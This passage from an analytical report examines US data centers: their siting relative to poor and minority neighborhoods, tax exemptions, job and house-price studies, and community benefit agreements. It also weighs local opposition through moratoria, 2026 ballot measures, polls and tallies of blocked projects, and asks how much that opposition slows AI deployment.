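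That conclusion goes further than the calculation, which only shows that the locations developers have announced are about as polluting as current ones. In the team's data, an extra megawatt-hour causes $3.76 of local pollution damage in the cleanest of 13 grid regions and $17.06 in the dirtiest. Moving a data center from the dirtiest region to the cleanest would cut that damage by 78 percent, provided the cleaner region could supply the power without running dirtier plants. Better siting could reduce the damage, but with growth this large the total would still rise.

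### Which came first

A map of today's neighborhoods cannot show whether the data center or the residents came first. *Access to Interpretable Data to Support Disproportionate Health Risks from Industrial Releases* describes two ways polluting facilities and minority neighborhoods end up near each other. Companies may choose places where residents have little money or political power to resist, or a facility may lower land values, so that people who can afford to leave do and people with fewer housing options move in. Both can happen in the same neighborhood over time.

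A neighborhood can also attract data centers and lower-income residents for separate reasons. For example, developers may want old industrial land for its high-capacity power lines, while residents may move nearby because housing is cheap. In that case, moving the data center would not change who lives there.

Suppose a tract was 40 percent nonwhite when a data center opened there in 2010 and 60 percent nonwhite in 2020. From the 2020 figure alone, it would look as if the company had chosen a mostly nonwhite neighborhood. The increase does not show that the data center drove white residents away, because similar tracts without data centers may have changed just as much.

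Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use the 2020 census, so data centers that opened before then may already have affected who was living nearby. Planned sites don't have this problem because the census came first, but the population around them may have changed by the time they open.

The 2020 census would miss many of the people who will live near a data center in Augusta, Georgia, when it opens. Officials authorized the $2 billion project in 2022 without a public hearing, according to ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026). Zakiya Mabery had bought a home in a new development a ten-minute walk away only months earlier, and two-thirds of the people who have moved into the development since then are Black.

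People who knowingly move near a data center may get a cheaper home in return for living with it. Mabery did not have that choice, and she said her household would never have bought the house if it had known about the project. Fairness therefore depends less on the order of events than on whether buyers could find out what officials had approved.

Race is also linked to whether a community gets a hearing before construction. ABC News cites Harvard research in which communities that had one were nearly 80 percent white on average, while those that didn't were roughly 60 percent people of color. Zoning may explain part of the gap, because farmland usually has to be rezoned, while an industrial site in a city may qualify for by-right approval.

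### What existing pollution adds

Residents near a freeway or an old factory may breathe dirty air even before a data center arrives. Researchers call the combined effect of several pollution sources, together with poverty and poor health, a cumulative burden. Hampton and Nost's results are most useful as evidence of this burden because their figures include pollution from every source.

The nonprofit Front and Centered compared the locations of 81 data centers in Washington state with the state Department of Health's *Washington Environmental Health Disparities Map*, which ranks census tracts from 1 to 10 using pollution and social conditions. Nearly half of the data centers were in tracts ranked 7 or higher, Inside Climate News reports. Each rank contains a tenth of the tracts, so 40 percent of all tracts rank that high. If data centers were spread evenly across tracts, about 32 of the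 81 would be in those areas, compared with the roughly 40 that Front and Centered found.

More than half of the data centers were also in tracts with the highest proportions of people of color. This finding partly overlaps with the ranking, which includes race as a factor. A high rank does not mean that a data center is a major polluter there, since it may add very little to the exhaust from a nearby freeway.

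The same amount of extra pollution can still do more harm where people are already in poor health. Suppose pollution from a data center raises the risk of death by 0.5 percent in two neighborhoods of 10,000 people. In the healthier one, 80 people die in an ordinary year, so the pollution causes 0.4 extra deaths a year. In the other, 120 people die in an ordinary year, so it causes 0.6. A regulator that allowed the same increase in pollution in both places would accept 50 percent more deaths from it in the neighborhood with poorer health.

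## Taxes, jobs and house prices in host communities

Officials who accept a data center's noise and exhaust usually do so for the tax revenue. A local government can tax the land, the buildings and often the computers inside them. Construction provides a few years of work, and the finished site employs some permanent staff. The developer may also pay for roads, water pipes or fire equipment that residents can use, and some communities negotiate cash payments.

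### Loudoun County's tax revenue

Loudoun County, Virginia, says data centers generate nearly half of its property tax revenue, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. The county has cut residential real estate taxes by 38 percent since 2010. Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, told Straight Arrow that the owner of a median-priced home now saves more than $3,000 a year. If $3,000 is 38 percent of what the owner would otherwise owe, the yearly bill is about $4,900 instead of $7,900.

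Data centers may not account for all of that saving, because rising home values also let a county collect the same revenue at a lower tax rate. Loudoun has also come to depend on one industry. If data centers stopped paying taxes, other property owners would have to pay nearly twice as much to make up the loss. Computers lose value quickly, so the revenue lasts only as long as operators keep replacing them.

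A small community can gain even more relative to its size. Richland Parish, Louisiana, has collected so much tax from a Meta project that its school system gave teachers bonuses of up to $50,000.

### What exemptions give away

El Paso, Texas, agreed to waive 80 percent of the property tax on a $1.5 billion Meta data center for 35 years, according to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026). Shaolei Ren estimates that a data center lasts 15 or 20 years, so El Paso may never collect the full tax.

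Tax exemptions can also shift costs to people who live far from any data center. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, or about $180 per resident. Residents of counties with no data centers share that cost, while Loudoun homeowners get lower property tax bills.

An exemption is still worthwhile if the developer would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because a fifth of a large tax bill is better than nothing. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) estimates that state incentives equal about 2 percent of construction spending in the median county with hyperscale sites and 62 percent in the median county with co-location sites.

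In a magazine article based on this research, Bahar and Wright conclude that the hyperscale projects are "largely investments that would have happened anyway," but they acknowledge in their paper that it cannot establish whether this is true. Two percent of a $1 billion project is $20 million, which could decide between two similar sites. The 62 percent figure is also questionable. The calculation divides each state's total subsidy among the counties in the sample, which excludes established hubs such as Northern Virginia, so it may assign some of the hubs' subsidies to smaller host counties.

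Even if incentives influence developers, communities as a group can lose by offering them. When two towns have equally good sites, each has reason to offer slightly more than the other, until the winner has given away most of the tax revenue from the project. If neither had offered anything, one of them would still have got the project.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Data centers employ many more people during construction than afterward. The figures below come from Brookings and, for Sarpy County, from Bahar and Wright's article.

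| Site | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Kansas City | About 1,500 | 100 |
| Meta, El Paso (planned) | 1,800 | 100 |
| Meta, Sarpy County, Nebraska | More than 1,300 at the peak | More than 300 |
| Microsoft, West Des Moines, Iowa (several data centers) | At least 3,000 | 400 |

The construction work is still valuable. If the 1,500 builders in Kansas City each worked for two years, the 100 permanent employees would need 30 years to do as much work. But many of the jobs may go to outsiders. Greg Wright told Straight Arrow that data centers need specialized skills, especially once running, and that rural sites often hire from elsewhere.

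Industry job forecasts can be much higher than on-site staffing because they count jobs outside the site. *Data Centers* (2026) cites a Brazilian study, commissioned by the developer Scala Data Centers and another company, which estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data center would sustain about 1,860 permanent jobs. Bahar and Wright estimate that a typical hyperscale campus, which draws 100 to 500 megawatts, has 50 to 200 on-site staff.

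The Brazilian study uses an input-output model, which traces spending from the data center to its suppliers and then to their suppliers. The model estimates how many jobs that spending supports, wherever they are. It generally does not account for whether the workers would have had other jobs anyway, so the total does not measure new jobs for a town's residents.

A small permanent workforce can suit some places. The American Planning Association's *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development* points out that a community with a shrinking workforce may need tax revenue more than it needs jobs.

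### Effects on local employment and wages

Developers tend to choose counties that are already growing, which makes a data center's effect hard to measure. A standard comparison with other counties suggests that a county's first large data center raises private employment by about 15 percent. Bahar and Wright tried to account for the earlier growth with a synthetic control. For each of 93 host counties, they combined counties without a large data center into a weighted average whose employment had followed the same path before the opening. Six years after the first opening, employment in the host counties was only 4 to 5 percent higher than in these averages.

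That gain amounts to roughly 4,400 jobs in the median host county, a large number for sites with so few staff. Half the host counties later attracted more data centers, which may explain part of the gain. The estimates are also noisy. In a test that assigned made-up opening dates to 300 counties with no large data center, 63 percent showed a gap at least as large as the host counties' average.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes revised results from Bahar and Wright, who now use data on about 1,500 facilities and compare host areas with places where developers announced a data center and then canceled it. This is a better comparison because developers considered both groups of sites suitable. But it includes only 52 canceled projects, and it would exaggerate the benefits if developers canceled some of them because the local economy was weakening. Employment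 rose 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, but from such a small base that the typical county gained only about 100 to 200 jobs.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses a shift-share method. It predicts data center growth in each county by multiplying a characteristic the county already had (the share) by the industry's growth elsewhere (the shift), then tests whether counties with more predicted growth did better. The highway instrument in the study of electricity prices follows the same logic.

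The May 2026 version used a county's proximity to a long-distance fiber hub and its share of the national urban college population in 1980. The second is a weak point, because places with many graduates in 1980 had other reasons to prosper after 1995. One of the paper's checks implies that having any data center raises a county's employment by more than 17 percent, which is hard to believe.

In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues instead use places where the terrain made fiber routes cheap to build and places with network access points. These characteristics do not systematically predict county growth before the data center boom, which makes the method more convincing. The team still finds gains in employment, wages and house prices.

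Two other studies disagree about total employment. Georgia Tech reports that its researchers Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found gains, mostly in metropolitan areas. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* found no measurable effect in Texas, according to Bahar and Wright.

| Study | Total employment | Wages | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | No measurable change | Not reported | Not reported |
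| Yue and Zeng, via Georgia Tech | 3.5% higher | 5% higher | Not reported |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | 3.9% higher for each 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue | 5.9% higher in total | About 8% higher |
| Bahar and Wright, May version | 4–5% higher | About 3% higher | No significant change |
| Bahar and Wright, revised, via Brookings | No overall figure; 100–200 jobs | No change | 2–5% higher |

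The 8 percent figure is the paper's result expressed as a difference in 2020 price levels. The house price result held up when the team compared counties only within the same state, but the total employment result was no longer statistically significant.

Bahar and Wright's revised estimate best fits the number of people who work at these sites. It suggests that a host county gains a modest number of technical jobs but no general rise in pay. The rural results matter most for future projects, but they conflict. Yue and Zeng found that rural areas gained much less than cities, while Bahar and Wright, in their May version, found larger percentage gains in counties with fewer jobs.

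### House prices near data centers

Homes are much more expensive in counties with many data centers. Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing?* (2026) cites a National Association of Realtors report in which the median home costs $431,750 in counties with ten or more data centers and $174,500 in counties with none. But only 1 percent of counties have ten or more, and they include places such as Silicon Valley, where homes would be expensive anyway.

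George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) also reports higher prices near data centers within Northern Virginia. The study used 2023 sales and found the pattern for houses, townhomes and condos, according to the City of Linn Valley's *Will this hurt my property value?*. The study does not show that data centers raised prices, because the roads, utilities and employers that attract data centers also attract homebuyers.

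Suppose homes near a business district sell for $800,000 and similar homes farther out sell for $600,000. If a data center then opens near the first group and lowers each home's value by $20,000, those homes still sell for $180,000 more than the ones farther out.

Researchers need prices from before and after the opening to detect that loss. Liu's Princeton thesis, *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (2026), compares homes within 1.5 miles of data centers in Virginia and Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away. On average, completing a data center had no clear effect on prices, but medium and large sites lowered them by 1.3 to 1.8 percent, or $6,500 to $9,000 on a $500,000 home.

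Many homes within 1.5 miles are too far away to hear the fans, so the closest homes could have lost much more than the average. If homes were evenly spread and only those within half a mile lost value, a ninth of the homes would bear the whole loss, and their prices would have fallen by about 12 to 16 percent.

Averages across counties can mislead too. Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern* describes an appraisal study for a proposed data center in Indiana. Homes near existing data centers rose 42 percent in value, compared with 41 percent in the surrounding areas. But nearby homes rose more than the county average only in St. Joseph County, where they gained 49 percent compared with 32 percent. In the other three counties, they gained less than the average.

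Data centers may affect rents differently during construction and after completion. Straight Arrow reported that Bahar and Wright had found no significant rise in home prices, but that rents might rise by 2 to 5 percent during construction. In their revised results, home prices rise by 2 to 5 percent. Liu finds that rents near medium and large data centers fell after completion. Both rent findings could be right, because construction workers need housing across the county for a few years, while the noise near the site mostly begins when it opens.

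A countywide rise in home prices makes owners wealthier but means that renters who hope to buy need a larger deposit.

### County revenue and neighborhood noise

Liu's results and the county studies are compatible, because a data center's tax revenue goes to the whole county while its noise affects only a few streets. The county can therefore prosper even as the homes beside the data center lose value.

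Suppose a data center pays $10 million a year to a county of 100,000 households, which uses the money to cut each household's annual taxes by $100. As in the report's opening example, 500 households live within earshot and would each need $3,000 a year to be no worse off.

| | Full tax | 80% exemption |
|---|---|---|
| County revenue | $10 million | $2 million |
| Tax cut per household | $100 | $20 |
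| Net loss for each household within earshot | $2,900 | $2,980 |
| Cost of compensating all 500 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Share of revenue needed | 15% | 75% |

If the county collected the full tax, it could compensate every neighbor and have $8.5 million left. The exemption eliminates most of the revenue that could have funded that compensation.

Loudoun's tax cut is large enough to cover a $3,000 loss for a typical homeowner. Renters hear the same noise but pay no property tax directly, and their landlords may not pass on the saving. People across a county or state line get nothing. For example, Tennessee residents who breathe exhaust from xAI's turbines in Southaven have no claim on any property tax the company pays to Mississippi communities.

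### Community benefit agreements

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises payments, jobs or limits on a project's effects in return for local support. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated one for a 450,000-square-foot data center to which the cloud company CoreWeave had committed $6 billion. Brookings reports that the agreement limits water use to 20,000 gallons a day, requires clean energy and sets strict noise levels. The developer will also pay $20 million for economic development and sustainability, according to Third Way's *No Free Ride*. That is about a third of 1 percent of CoreWeave's commitment. People living beside the site probably benefit more from the noise limit than from the city's $20 million.

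Cedar Rapids, Iowa, made a different deal with Google and the data center company QTS. It offered a 70 percent tax exemption for 20 years if the project created at least 31 full-time jobs paying $26.20 an hour or more. Google agreed to pay the city $400,000 a year for 15 years, and QTS agreed to pay $18 million over 18 years. The two payments total about $1.4 million a year. If the sites would otherwise owe $5 million a year in property tax, the exemption would cost $3.5 million a year, more than twice what the companies pay. A community should subtract the tax it gives up before counting such payments as a benefit.

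None of these agreements pays the nearest households directly. Doing so would compensate the people who are harmed, but developers could find it cheaper to pay them than to reduce the noise. Paying the 291 homes in Great Oak $3,000 a year each would cost $873,000. At that rate, the payments would take 34 years to reach the estimated $30 million cost of Amazon's fan retrofit. Direct payments therefore work better alongside a firm noise limit, or on a scale that rises with the measured sound. A developer that knows the scale before it designs the site has a reason to buy quieter equipment.

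A more basic objection is that payments buy consent from places in no position to refuse. A poor town may accept less money for the same harm because it needs the money more. Hicks told Straight Arrow that officials in wealthy areas such as Northern Virginia are better able to hire experienced lawyers and utility experts. The objection grows stronger as new projects move to poorer, more rural places. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of 46 canceled or stalled projects by the consultancy Carbon Direct, finds that developers tend to negotiate benefit packages late.

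The size of a payment does not show whether a community bargained freely. Saline Township's $14 million comes to about $6,100 per resident, many times Lancaster's figure, but the township accepted the deal only because it feared losing in court.

Banning payments would not help a town like that, because it might get the data center anyway and receive nothing. Strengthening the town's position before talks begin would do more good, for instance with state-funded lawyers and contracts that residents can read. Brookings notes that some current contracts hide the sections on water, energy and cost-sharing. It also describes a proposal to make developers contribute at least 0.5 percent of gross revenue each year to a local fund. A minimum that applied everywhere would stop poor towns from underbidding one another.

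A better deal for the town could still leave the residents nearest the project with nothing, because the council signs on their behalf. An agreement could let those households choose between a yearly payment and an offer to buy their home at its pre-project value.

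## Local opposition and its effect on AI deployment

Many residents would rather stop a data center than bargain over payments for it. Since 2025, residents in the United States have stopped enough projects to worry developers, although technology companies are also spending more on computing than ever. A refusal slows AI deployment only if the developer can't build the same capacity somewhere else at about the same time.

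### How opponents stop a project

Most successful campaigns end without a formal refusal. Carbon Direct examined 46 US projects that community opposition canceled or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. It included a project if the announced load was at least 100 megawatts or the developer described it as serving AI.

| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| Developer withdrew before a formal vote | 20 |
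| Stalled by a moratorium, court order, election or unresolved rezoning | 14 |
| Officials voted to refuse | 7 |
| Developer withdrew and revised the plan | 3 |
| Local government banned data centers in its zoning code | 3 |

The numbers add up to 47, so Carbon Direct probably counted one project under two outcomes. The list shows how opposition succeeds but not how often, because it leaves out every campaign that failed.

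A hearing lets opponents show officials and the developer how many voters are angry. According to Common Dreams, 800 people filled a board meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, in November 2025 to oppose a billion-dollar project linked to Meta, and the developer withdrew. An organizer in Indiana told Fortune (2026) that more than a dozen projects there had lost rezoning petitions.

Withdrawing an application can also let a developer refile sooner than it could after a refusal. Google planned a data center in Franklin Township, Indiana, through a shell company, and a local reporter revealed its role in July 2025. That September, Google withdrew minutes before the decisive council vote. A refusal would have made it wait a year to apply again, while the withdrawal preserved a three-month window for refiling. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, however, supervisors voted 5–2 to reject the developer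 Balico's request to withdraw and then 6–1 to refuse the rezoning.

Opponents can also overturn an approval. The town council in Warrenton, Virginia, approved an Amazon data center 4–3 in February 2023. Opponents sued under the state's public-records law, and in November 2024 voters defeated all four members who had supported the project. The new council reversed the approval, and a judge later ruled the permit illegal. In Peculiar, Missouri, the aldermen approved a rezoning 6–0 in April 2024. Six months later, after an outcry over confidentiality agreements, they voted unanimously to remove data centers from the zoning code.

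These methods work best before construction. The next election may be a year or two away, and by then a developer that has started building can cite the money it has already spent, as the developer in Saline Township did.

### Moratoria

A moratorium stops officials from accepting or approving applications for a set time, usually while they write new rules. Passing one can be easier than refusing a project, because officials don't have to find fault with that project. In September 2026, commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, voted unanimously for a one-year pause on new hyperscale AI data centers, as Dorsainvil (2026) reported in *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*.

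*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium in November although nobody had applied to build a very large data center there. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its existing moratorium to June 2027. In Memphis, where xAI already operates, an 18-month pause failed in a 6–6 council vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7–5.

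The length of a moratorium matters greatly to a developer. The four-month moratorium in Marshalltown, Iowa, may cost a developer little more than extra interest and option fees. An eighteen-month moratorium lasts nearly as long as the largest campuses take to go from empty land to operation. A moratorium can also fail in court, as Imperial County's did.

Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* report. Maine's bill would have blocked new data centers over 20 megawatts until late 2027. It reached the governor's desk in the spring, Fortune reported, but Rogelberg listed it in June among the moratoria that had failed. Data Center Watch said Maine came within one House vote of the country's first statewide ban.

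In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers. By September, Governor Kathy Hochul had launched what the state called the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale sites. Data Center Watch (2026) cited the moratorium in *Briefing 09/24/2026* as part of a wider move to regulate before developers apply.

### The ballot measures of 2026

Voters in 13 states faced at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026, 41 of them scheduled for the November 3 general election. By November 4 they had decided 47, and 46 of the results favored tighter control, Greenwood reports, citing a count by the election website Ballotpedia. Some voters approved new restrictions, while others rejected proposals that would have encouraged development.

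*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry's only win in the November votes was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that the overall vote against data center development was 77 percent. It also reports that the successful measures all banned construction or halted planned projects. This claim is stronger than Ballotpedia's "tighter controls" and may not be true of every measure.

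Towns that vote on data centers are probably more opposed to them than most, so the 46 to 1 record doesn't mean that 98 percent of American towns would vote the same way. Citizens started more than half of the November measures, and people rarely collect signatures for a vote they expect to lose. A town that is content with its data center has no reason to hold a vote. Still, organizers often misjudge their neighbors, so the lopsided result suggests that opposition in these places went well beyond the people who attend hearings.

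A ballot measure that passes can bind a council that would prefer to approve a project, and it is harder to reverse than a council vote. But it applies only within the town, and it usually can't undo a court settlement or block a power line that a state regulator has approved.

### What the polls measure

National polls also show broad opposition, but their questions cover different things. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults in January 2026.

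| Effect of data centers on | Mostly bad | Mostly good |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% |

A quarter of respondents had heard nothing about data centers, and many others were unsure of their effects. Democrats were more negative than Republicans on every question, though a third of Republicans thought data centers were bad for energy costs.

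People who had heard a lot about data centers were more negative than those who had heard a little. On energy costs, 67 percent of the first group were negative, compared with 42 percent of the second. Learning more may turn people against data centers, but people who live near a disputed project would also hear more about it.

Opposition is much higher when pollsters ask whether people would accept a data center near them. *Working class neighborhoods are resisting data centers* (Merchant, 2026) cites a Heatmap poll of more than 4,000 Americans, published in June 2026, in which 55 percent strongly opposed one in their area. Rogelberg reported that about seven in ten were opposed when milder opposition was included. Fortune cites a Gallup survey in which 71 percent were opposed, a higher share than opposed a nuclear or gas plant.

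People may expect little noise from a nearby project but still oppose it because of electricity bills or a dislike of AI. The gap between Pew's 30 percent on quality of life and Heatmap's seven in ten therefore need not mean that opinion swung that far in five months.

### Counting blocked projects

The best-known figures come from Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to US data centers. It is an initiative of 10a Labs, a company that sells intelligence about AI. It counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. It said this roughly matched its total for all of 2025, which Fortune reports as 48 projects worth $156 billion. The number of projects was therefore 56 percent higher, but their value was 17 percent lower.

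The count then fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Other organizations have published later figures:

- Relae, as Carbon Direct is now called, counted 16 projects that opposition stopped in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.
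- By early October, cancellations for the year had passed $260 billion, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), which drew on public records and financial information.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
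| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Carbon Direct | January 2024–May 2026 | Canceled, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| Relae, value from McLaren | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | 2026, to early October | Canceled | Not reported | More than $260 billion |

Carbon Direct's total for more than two years is barely larger than Data Center Watch's for 2025 alone, largely because they use different definitions. Carbon Direct counts only AI projects with clear evidence that opposition was a main cause, while Data Center Watch includes other data centers and temporary delays. Adding up Data Center Watch's quarterly totals could also count a project twice if it was delayed in one quarter and refused in the next.

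The totals for 2025 are harder to reconcile. Data Center Watch valued the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter at $98 billion, which would be 63 percent of its total for the year. Carbon Direct places 21 of its 25 cancellations in the second half. Both can be right if a few very expensive projects were delayed in the spring and many smaller ones were canceled in the autumn, but the two counts would still show opposition rising along different curves.

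Carbon Direct's own numbers also conflict. It reports six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 by May 2026, which add up to at least 52, but its list has only 46. The 2026 figure seems to come from other trackers, since the list leaves only 15 projects for that year.

All of these organizations sell research or advice on the subject, so they have some interest in making the risk look large. Carbon Direct publishes its list of projects, which lets others check it, but Data Center Watch charges for its project-level data.

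### Delays, cancellations and announced value

Totals of "blocked or delayed" projects count delays and cancellations alike, although their effects are very different. Suppose a company plans to add 1 gigawatt a year for five years, and opposition affects a tenth of each year's plans. If the affected projects each open a year late, the company has 4.9 gigawatts at the end instead of 5. If it cancels them and builds no replacements, it has 4.5 gigawatts, a shortfall five times as large.

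The dollar figures are also a poor measure of loss. An announcement usually gives the cost of a finished campus, often including computers that the company has not yet bought and can install elsewhere if it loses the site. The company may lose only what it spent on the land option, engineering studies, legal fees and deposits. Some announced projects would have failed anyway, for lack of a tenant or a loan.

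Fortune's estimate that blocked projects equal 8 to 20 percent of a year's capital spending does not measure a cut in spending. The range matches the result of dividing $64 billion and $156 billion by the $785 billion that the credit-rating agency Moody's expected six large computing companies to spend in 2026. Opposition did not reduce those companies' spending by $156 billion, and smaller developers had proposed many of the blocked sites.

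Carbon Direct understates the value of some projects. It lists the Warrenton project at $39 million, which covers only the land. It found no usable figure for about a quarter of the projects it lists.

### Who resists, and does it work?

In 2026, two writers with no national study to cite disagreed in the socialist magazine Jacobin about who fights data centers. The sociologist Holly Buck called the resistance "not in my backyard" politics led by educated, middle-class people. Aaron Regunberg, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, replied that it came mainly from working-class communities.

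Geoff Holtzman, a philosopher and data scientist, matched 1,479 operating, proposed and canceled data centers to census tracts to compare local resistance by income. His post, *Data Center Blocking Ain't Class Warfare*, calls this a "non-rigorous study" that he carried out during two basketball games with some initial code from the AI model Claude. Merchant reports that 19.0 percent of data centers in the poorest quarter of the tracts met resistance, compared with 3.8 percent in the richest quarter. Because the quarters divide only the tracts in the data, not all tracts in the country, the poorest quarter includes tracts with median incomes up to $72,000, only slightly below the national median.

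Holtzman's other figures suggest a problem with that comparison. According to his post, 58.5 percent of canceled or suspended projects had faced pushback, as had 16.5 percent of those still in the pipeline. Gadget Review's *Working-Class Neighborhoods Are Resisting Data Centers* reports that 28.2 percent of contested projects ended in cancellation or suspension, compared with 5.2 percent of the others. (The post gives 27 percent for contested projects.) These percentages fit together only if about a tenth of all proposals failed. For every 1,000 proposals, that gives roughly:

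| | Canceled or suspended | Still planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met documented resistance | 58 | 149 | 207 |
| No documented resistance | 42 | 751 | 793 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

About 21 percent of proposals met resistance, but the highest rate in any income quarter was 19.0 percent. An overall rate can't exceed the highest rate among its parts, so the income comparison must include other sites, almost certainly the operating data centers. Many of those opened before the current wave of opposition, and they are in richer tracts, with a median income of $105,000 compared with $89,000 for proposed sites.

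Counting proposals and operating data centers together could considerably exaggerate the gap in opposition rates between poor and rich tracts. Suppose a fifth of proposals met resistance in both, and no operating data center had. If proposals made up 95 percent of the sites in the poorest quarter of tracts and 19 percent in the richest, the rates would still be 19 and 3.8 percent. The real mix is probably less extreme, so some gap may remain, but a fair test would compare only proposals.

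The median income around canceled projects is almost the same in both studies, at $84,000 in Holtzman's data and about $82,000 in Carbon Direct's. Carbon Direct still seems to contradict Holtzman, because it finds few successful campaigns in poor places. Only two of its 46 projects were in areas that meet the EPA's threshold for a high concentration of low-income residents, and four were in areas that meet the threshold for people of color. The places around canceled projects in both studies are poor compared with the tracts that have traditionally hosted data centers but slightly richer than the country as a whole, so neither Buck's educated middle class nor Regunberg's working class describes them very well.

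### Why the cancellation rates don't prove cause

Contested projects in Holtzman's data were more than five times as likely to fail as uncontested ones. If resistance caused the whole difference, contested projects would have failed at the uncontested rate of 5.2 percent without it, and resistance would account for about 47 of the 58 contested failures in the table, or just under 5 percent of all proposals.

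Even that estimate could be too high. A huge campus may attract more opponents and have more trouble finding power and money. A project that spends three years in planning has more time to anger neighbors and to lose its tenant. Reporters may also look for opposition after a cancellation and miss an equally angry campaign against a project that survives.

The figure could also be too low. A developer may drop a site because it expects resistance, before any has been organized, and the data would count this as an uncontested failure. According to Rogelberg, Data Center Watch found that the rumor of a project was sometimes enough to start a campaign.

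Local opposition almost certainly affected deployment in some cases, such as the Warrenton election. To estimate its average effect, researchers would need to compare contested and uncontested proposals of similar size, age, power supply and zoning, and record whether a project's financial or grid problems began before the protests.

### Blocked gigawatts and new gigawatts

For AI companies, the amount of capacity they can't build matters more than the number of canceled projects. Carbon Direct found a stated power demand for only 15 of the 46 projects it examined, totaling about 8.2 gigawatts. If the other 31 were as large on average, the total would be about 25 gigawatts, though developers that gave no figure may have planned smaller sites.

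The Berkeley forecast's central case implies about 17 gigawatts of new grid connections a year between 2024 and 2030, or about 41 gigawatts over the 28 months that Carbon Direct covers. The blocked capacity would be roughly a fifth to three-fifths of that. Growth was probably slower early in the period, which would make the proportion higher.

Local opposition may not have reduced the country's computing capacity by the full 8 or 25 gigawatts. Most announced projects will fail or be delayed even if no neighbor objects, because together they would use more than three times the electricity in the Berkeley forecast for 2030.

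Losing a site reduces a company's computing capacity only if the company then has too few sites for the chips it can get. Suppose it can get enough chips for ten campuses this year. If it has 14 approved sites with power, it can lose three and still use all the chips. If it has 11, losing three leaves it without sites for two campuses' worth of chips.

Up to half of the data center capacity planned for 2026 could be late, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. Local opposition is only one possible reason, along with shortages of chips, transformers and grid connections. Fortune reported that in May 2026 Moody's considered semiconductor shortages a more immediate limit than opposition, with memory prices forecast to rise more than 50 percent in a single quarter. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked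 or delayed*, warned that attributing delays only to local resistance and permitting "oversimplifies a complex landscape."

The effect of a local refusal also depends on whether the site has power. A site with several hundred megawatts available is hard to replace, so a refusal there can delay the developer by years, because it has to join another queue for a grid connection. A refusal at a site still waiting for its connection may have almost no effect. A count of refused projects that gave more weight to sites with secured power would be a much better guide to the effect on AI than the projects' total dollar value.

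Local opposition has not so far stopped the expansion of data centers, though growth might have been faster without it. In October 2026, construction starts were still rising quickly despite cancellations and moratoria, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. Moody's expected the six companies' capital spending to reach nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Rising spending partly reflects higher chip prices, so it overstates the increase in computing capacity.

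Local opposition could affect AI deployment more if chips become easier to get while approved sites become scarcer. TechSpot reports that the projects disrupted in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking then. The share is probably lower across the industry, because a group that monitors political risk tends to notice disputed projects first.

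### Projects that move or change

"Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate," Professor Aldrich says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*. This fits the history of other unpopular facilities, and it would explain how cancellations and construction can rise together. But the counts of blocked projects don't include what developers build elsewhere, so nobody can tell from them how often a replacement opens or how long it takes.

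A useful study would start with the canceled projects and look for later projects of similar size by the same developer or tenant in the same power market. It would have to separate replacements from sites the company was already planning. Developers often hold several options, so a campus that opens in the next county may already have been a backup before the first project was canceled.

Opposition can also change a project instead of moving it. Three of the 46 developers on Carbon Direct's list of stopped projects withdrew and revised their plans. The list probably understates how often this happens, because it would not include projects that won approval after a redesign. In Saline Township, opponents lost their dispute, but it still led to a noise limit and a ban on water cooling.

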